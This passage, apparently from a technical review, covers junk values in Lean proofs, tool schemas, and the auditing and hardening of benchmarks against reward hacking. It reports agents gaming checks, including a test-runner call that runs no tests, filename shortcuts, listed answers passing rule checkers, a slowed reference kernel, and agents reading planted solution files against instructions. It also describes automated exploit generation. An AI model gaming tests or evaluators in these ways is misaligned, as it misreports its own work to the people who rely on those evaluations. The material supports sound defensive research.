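Proof arguments also clutter simple expressions. Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, asked whether the convenience of junk values outweighed the risk of misreading a theorem. Jireh Loreaux replied that it did, and invited him to write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) using a mathlib division that accepts only divisors known to be invertible. The expression needs evidence that 3, 5 and 2/3 + 4/5 are non-zero. Loreaux's own version needed extra code for Lean to accept 3 and 5 automatically, and still included a short proof for the sum.

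General laws become longer too. Under x/0 = 0, the rule (a/b)(c/d) = (ac)/(bd) holds for all numbers. When division takes a proof that its divisor is not zero, stating the rule requires such proofs for b, d and bd.

The discussion that Boldt started also produced an example of the risk. The Riemann zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean assigns it the value ½(γ − log 4π), about −0.98, there as an indirect result of defining 1/0 as 0. The Riemann hypothesis concerns where this function is zero. If the assigned value had been 0, some natural-looking formal versions of the hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. Mathlib's version explicitly excludes the point 1, although this turned out to be unnecessary.

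AI provers weaken the case for junk values because people no longer have to write the longer proofs themselves. Clason and colleagues say that three months of one premium AI subscription would have covered all development of AutoIP, which has more than 22,000 lines of Lean code, excluding tests.

In one case, a junk value created work instead of saving it. The Moore–Penrose inverse gives the smallest best-fitting solution of an equation, even when no exact solution exists. In infinite-dimensional spaces, it may be defined for only some inputs. The first version in AutoIP, written by an AI agent, returned 0 for the others, so every later use required a condition that the input was in the domain and a new derivation of the same basic facts. The new version combines the domain with a linear function defined only on it. Replacing the first version took several hours of agent computing time.

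Natural domains still leave extra work for people who read the statements. One AutoIP lemma about solving noisy equations must take as an argument a proof that a particular function is bounded. AutoIP also builds on mathlib, so its theorems still need explicit conditions wherever they use mathlib's total functions. AutoIP therefore shows that natural domains are practical for new definitions, but not whether division throughout mathematics could go back to requiring a proof that the denominator is nonzero.

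### Tool schemas for language-model agents

A schema restricts the arguments of a tool call, much as a type restricts the inputs to an operation. It lists the tool's arguments, specifies whether each is text, a number or one of a fixed set of options, and may add limits such as a minimum value. The harness can reject a call that breaks the schema. It can also prevent the model from generating such a call by giving zero probability, at each step, to every token that would make the call invalid.

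Constrained output can prevent failures like the one Thangarajah and colleagues found in OpenCode, which could not read one model's tool calls. Constraining that model's output would have made the calls readable, though not necessarily correct.

Schemas help less when the hard part is finding the right value. A schema can require an order number to have eight digits but cannot ensure that it belongs to the right customer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained only on the original tools did well with those tools but usually failed when it had to look up the arguments first.

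Forcing a call to be valid can hide missing information. If a schema requires a delivery date and the user never gave one, constrained output makes the model supply a date anyway. The designer can avoid this by allowing "unknown" as an answer.

A valid call may also exploit a default. Suppose a tool runs every test whose name contains a given string and reports success if none of them fails. If an agent passes "zzz" and no test name contains it, the tool runs no tests and reports success. The schema accepts the call because it allows any string. Restricting the argument to the names of existing tests would prevent this, but the agent could still choose the easiest test.

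A better fix is to change what the tool returns. A result type with three outcomes (passed, failed and nothing run) forces the harness programmer to write a rule for the third, though that rule could still count it as a pass.

### Well-typed results that are wrong

Types work best when the error can be detected from the value itself. Feldt's aircraft brake controllers earned a perfect score because the simulator stored a huge force as zero. They could not have benefited if its arithmetic had returned a failure whenever a number was too large to store. By contrast, the GPU kernel that skipped the ReLU calculation returned an array with the right dimensions and number format, so a type that specified only those properties would not have caught negative entries that ReLU should have set to zero.

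The false contacts in PhysX are even harder to exclude with types. The force that threw the can out of the basket was a finite vector in newtons, as a contact force should be, but the objects were not touching. A refinement type could set a maximum force, but a false contact can produce a force below that maximum, and a real collision can exceed it. The maximum would also be another convention, and it could make a task harder, as Zhou and colleagues' permanent limit on separation speed did for one policy.

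## Finding exploitable conventions before training

The most direct way to find out whether a policy depends on a convention is to change the convention, keep the task the same and score the policy again. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026) describes a task where an agent had to write a script that judged the health of disks from their diagnostic data. The test files' names contained phrases such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd", so the agent wrote a script that read the names and ignored the data. Renaming the files would expose this without making the task any harder.

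### Changing the convention and scoring again

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a convention and write an alternative that leaves the task unchanged.
2. Score a solution known to be correct under both versions. Its score should stay the same.
3. Score the policy under both versions, with the same inputs and random seeds.
4. Treat a large drop as evidence that the policy depends on the convention.

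The second step matters because some changes make the task harder, as permanently limiting separation speed in PhysX did for one robot policy.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) applied a test of this kind to logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and identifies the eastbound ones. The model has to state a rule that separates the eastbound trains from the rest, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Many rules can be correct, so the usual checker tests only whether the rule gives every train in the puzzle the right label. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The names are arbitrary, so the researchers renamed every train and car and checked the same answer again. A real rule still passes, but a list of the old names fails because it no longer matches any of the trains.

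In 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed only with the original names, while the larger GPT-5 gave four. Some answers made the list look like a rule, for example by calling a train eastbound if it contained any one of several named cars. These also failed after renaming. Helff and colleagues link the shortcut to reinforcement learning in which a program scores each answer. No model without such training used the shortcut, but two of the three OLMo models with it didn't either.

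They also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps. The first was rewarded by the usual checker. Its scores with old and new names diverged after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second was rewarded by the checker with new names, and its gap stayed near zero.

Renaming does not detect every list. A rule could list the eastbound trains by giving the colour and length of every car in each one, and it would pass whatever the names were. The near-zero gap shows only that the second model did not rely on names.

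The test also covers only the conventions someone thinks to vary. Sticky actions expose a memorised sequence of Atari moves but not a policy that exploits the time limit. SIMUGUARD's replays change only how fast the simulator separates objects.

The test also requires a policy, which does not exist before training, so auditors have to use substitutes such as deliberately wrong answers or AI agents instructed to cheat.

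### Automated search for flaws

Using wrong answers in place of a trained policy's outputs takes the least compute. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran such an audit in plain Python, without a GPU. Ray took tasks with known answers, altered those answers in set ways to make them wrong, and gave each wrong answer to a lenient checker and a strict one. The cases to inspect are those that only the lenient checker accepts.

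One weakness came from a convention for reading JSON, the text format of many tool calls. If a call contains the same field twice, the parser keeps one value and drops the other, so a malformed call can pass. The lenient checker accepted 437 of 500 wrong tool calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, checking the argument values to 187, and three further checks to zero.

Ray deliberately put the flaws in the lenient checkers, so these rates don't show how common such flaws are. However, math-verify, an existing open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. Accepting them is an error only if the task requires a marked answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, but it could parse only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for math-verify.

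A low rate of wrong acceptances can also be misleading. The validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them.

BenchJack, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, examines a whole benchmark instead of a single checker. Its input is the benchmark's code, and a coding agent carries out three stages:

1. It maps the evaluation, including the scoring code, the task files and every point where an agent's output reaches the evaluator.
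2. It searches for eight kinds of flaw. These include answers that the agent can reach, scoring code that runs the agent's text as a program, and error handling that defaults to a pass.
3. It writes an exploit, runs it through the official evaluation and keeps improving it. The exploit may use only what a model could see and do in a normal run, and it may not alter the benchmark beforehand.

The audit of ten benchmarks found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. Nine of the exploits achieved near-perfect scores, while the one for AgentBench passed all 300 database tasks but none of the other 603.

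MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, divides public data into training data and hidden test data. It uses a fixed random seed of 0, a convention that lets anyone reproduce the division. An agent with internet access could download the public data, repeat the division and recover the hidden answers. This exploit worked on 74 of 75 competitions. MLE-bench's grader also returned an empty score whenever it hit an error, and later code did not treat an empty score as a failure.

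Running the exploit helps prevent false alarms, because a harmless flaw will not raise the score. The count of 219 flaws is less strict, since it includes some that an agent may not be able to exploit on their own. Wang and colleagues warn that the code-scanning tools that assist BenchJack can raise false alarms and will certainly miss some flaws, a limit shared by the static checkers for Lean. An evaluation may take minutes or hours, depending largely on the benchmark. For slower evaluations, BenchJack can test its exploit on as few as five to ten tasks.

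### Loops of attack and repair

One round of repairs is often not enough. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, and the original exploits then almost never worked. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Patches were easiest to bypass where the agent and the evaluator ran in the same environment. On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

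A falling attack rate does not show whether honest solutions still pass. Zhong and colleagues added a check for this in June 2026. They first had three leading models attack 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the tests, and found that 323 tasks (16%) had at least one exploit. Their repair loop uses three agents:

1. A hacker has up to three attempts to pass the tests without doing the task.
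2. A fixer edits the tests or the environment to block a successful exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the repair only if the solver passes.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails or ten rounds have passed. In the full version, the hacker can read the tests for the first eight rounds, and fixers share repairs that apply to several tasks. Reading the tests helped the hacker find less obvious exploits. In KernelBench, one hacker slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own kernel, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Agents that could not see the tests did not find this trick in 49 attempts.

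To learn whether the repairs blocked exploits that had played no part in making them, Zhong and colleagues collected 15 published exploits for KernelBench and 8 for Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, while the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the test attacks and honest attempts below:

| Attempts that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
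|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using a published exploit | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without a hint | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The repaired KernelBench evaluator accepted 98% of honest solutions only after an extra step. The evaluator the loop first produced rejected every honest solution in the test. To save computation, the researchers had used KernelBench's reference program as the solver. That program never used PyTorch's standard method for compiling custom GPU code, so the loop kept repairs that blocked the method. The researchers then showed the fixer an honest kernel that had failed, and the fixer relaxed two of the defences.

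The fifth-round version shows why the attack rate means little without the share of honest solutions passed. As it came out of the loop, it passed 5% of the published exploits and no honest solutions. With its defences relaxed, it passed 98% of honest solutions but also 41% of the exploits. The relaxed version blocked every attack only from the eighth round onward.

On Terminal Bench, a language model was the solver, but the repairs still narrowed what counted as a solution. In one task, the fixer added a test that compared gradients with a reference, but the test also rejected legitimate programs that had modified the objective. Other tasks can't be repaired by changing the tests. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

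Zhong and colleagues estimate that all their repair runs and tests cost about $5,000 in model calls. The main KernelBench experiments also used eight H200 GPUs for about 48 hours. Some apparent exploits were false alarms. A language-model judge classed 10% of the successful attacks on Terminal Bench as honest solutions.

### Planted loopholes

Researchers can measure how likely a model is to use a loophole by planting one and recording every use, since finding a loophole does not show this.

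Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted loopholes in text games (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, May 2026). Some of the loopholes resemble careless conventions. Their Sudoku accepts zeros and ignores them when it checks for a win, and their Wordle accepts a short guess and fills the gap with correct letters. Agents had access to files that included the faulty code. Across 12 models, agents exploited a planted bug in 35% of runs on average and opened a hidden solution file in 13%. A model's use of one kind of loophole poorly predicted its use of the other. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited a bug in 28% of runs. The bug figures may include false alarms, because a weak model can trigger a bug by accident.

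In August 2026, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 terminal tasks. They placed each task's solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and installed a monitor that recorded any access to those files. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs and about $2,500 in model calls. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files:

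| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid a possible vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not access solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read the admin folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

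Telling the agent more about the loophole mostly reduced its use. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accessed the files more often after either vague warning than with no warning, and more often when the instruction named the folder than when it prohibited solutions and tests in general. Naming the folder may have helped the model find the files. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading the files but not running them.

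The vague warning about a vulnerability is the most realistic case, because a designer who knew the exact loophole could remove it. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but training could still reward the exploit in many runs.

The rates are a lower bound on cheating, since the monitor records only the use of planted loopholes. But not every recorded access was a deliberate attempt to cheat. A text search of the whole task folder would presumably open the files too. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder told agents not to explore it, but the note as printed only describes the folder's contents. Without an added instruction, an agent could reasonably have thought it was allowed to read the files. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

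### Whether repairs lead to subtler exploits

Patching known loopholes could make matters worse if it removes the obvious exploits and policies then learn ones that are harder to notice. Some evidence supports this concern. BenchJack bypassed most of the first patches, and the hacker in the KernelBench loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended. In a version of the Terminal Bench loop where the hacker could not read the tests, the repairs raised the success rate of published exploits, with honest solutions excluded, from 43% to 51%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the repairs had added scripts the exploits could hijack.

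Repairs do not always divert attacks elsewhere. Attacks from other sources also failed on the repaired KernelBench, including all 133 based on published exploits and the unprompted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The objection is most convincing where an agent can alter the evaluator itself, because blocking one method of tampering leaves many others. No repair forced the models to disguise their lists in the train puzzles, since that checker also accepted plain lists, although the disguised lists resemble the subtle exploits that critics fear.

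These attacks did not test what a policy would learn by training against the repaired evaluators. For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and scored the same programs against each version, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs. The train experiment included training, but its measure could detect only shortcuts that used names. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) warn that audits of fixed outputs may understate how often a policy in training produces exploitable errors, though they note that researchers have not measured this directly.

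### Failing closed

When an audit finds an undefined case, the designer must decide what reward to give it. The designer can fail closed and give no reward, or use a plausible default, such as a pass when the grader crashes.

Suppose a checker crashes on 10% of attempts, whether they are right or wrong, and is otherwise perfect. If a crash earns 0, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0. If a crash earns 1, right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0.1 on average. The difference is 0.9 under both rules, so in theory training favours right answers equally strongly. The rules differ when the policy can cause the crash, because a policy that always crashes the checker without solving anything earns 0 on every attempt under the first rule and 1 under the second.

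The studies that Gupta and Joshi review fit this account. Random errors mostly slow learning, but wrong acceptances that a policy can trigger do more damage. In one of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a model trained with a checker that passed any answer containing the word "python" ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In another study, a language-model judge sometimes approved empty answers, and five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into producing empty answers.

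Failing closed can also reduce performance. In one study in the review, a mathematics model scored 51.8 when its checker wrongly rejected some correct answers and 54.5 after the researchers fixed those errors. The harm can be greater if the undefined case is common among good solutions, because the policy learns to avoid those solutions. For instance, giving cut-off responses a reward of zero discourages long reasoning even when a problem needs it.

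Scoring an undefined case as zero is safe only if zero is the worst possible score. If an agent loses a point at every step, it gains by reaching a case that scores zero. In Feldt's aircraft brake simulator, a recorded force of zero was the best possible result. When scores can be negative or lower scores are better, failing closed means giving the undefined case the worst available score.
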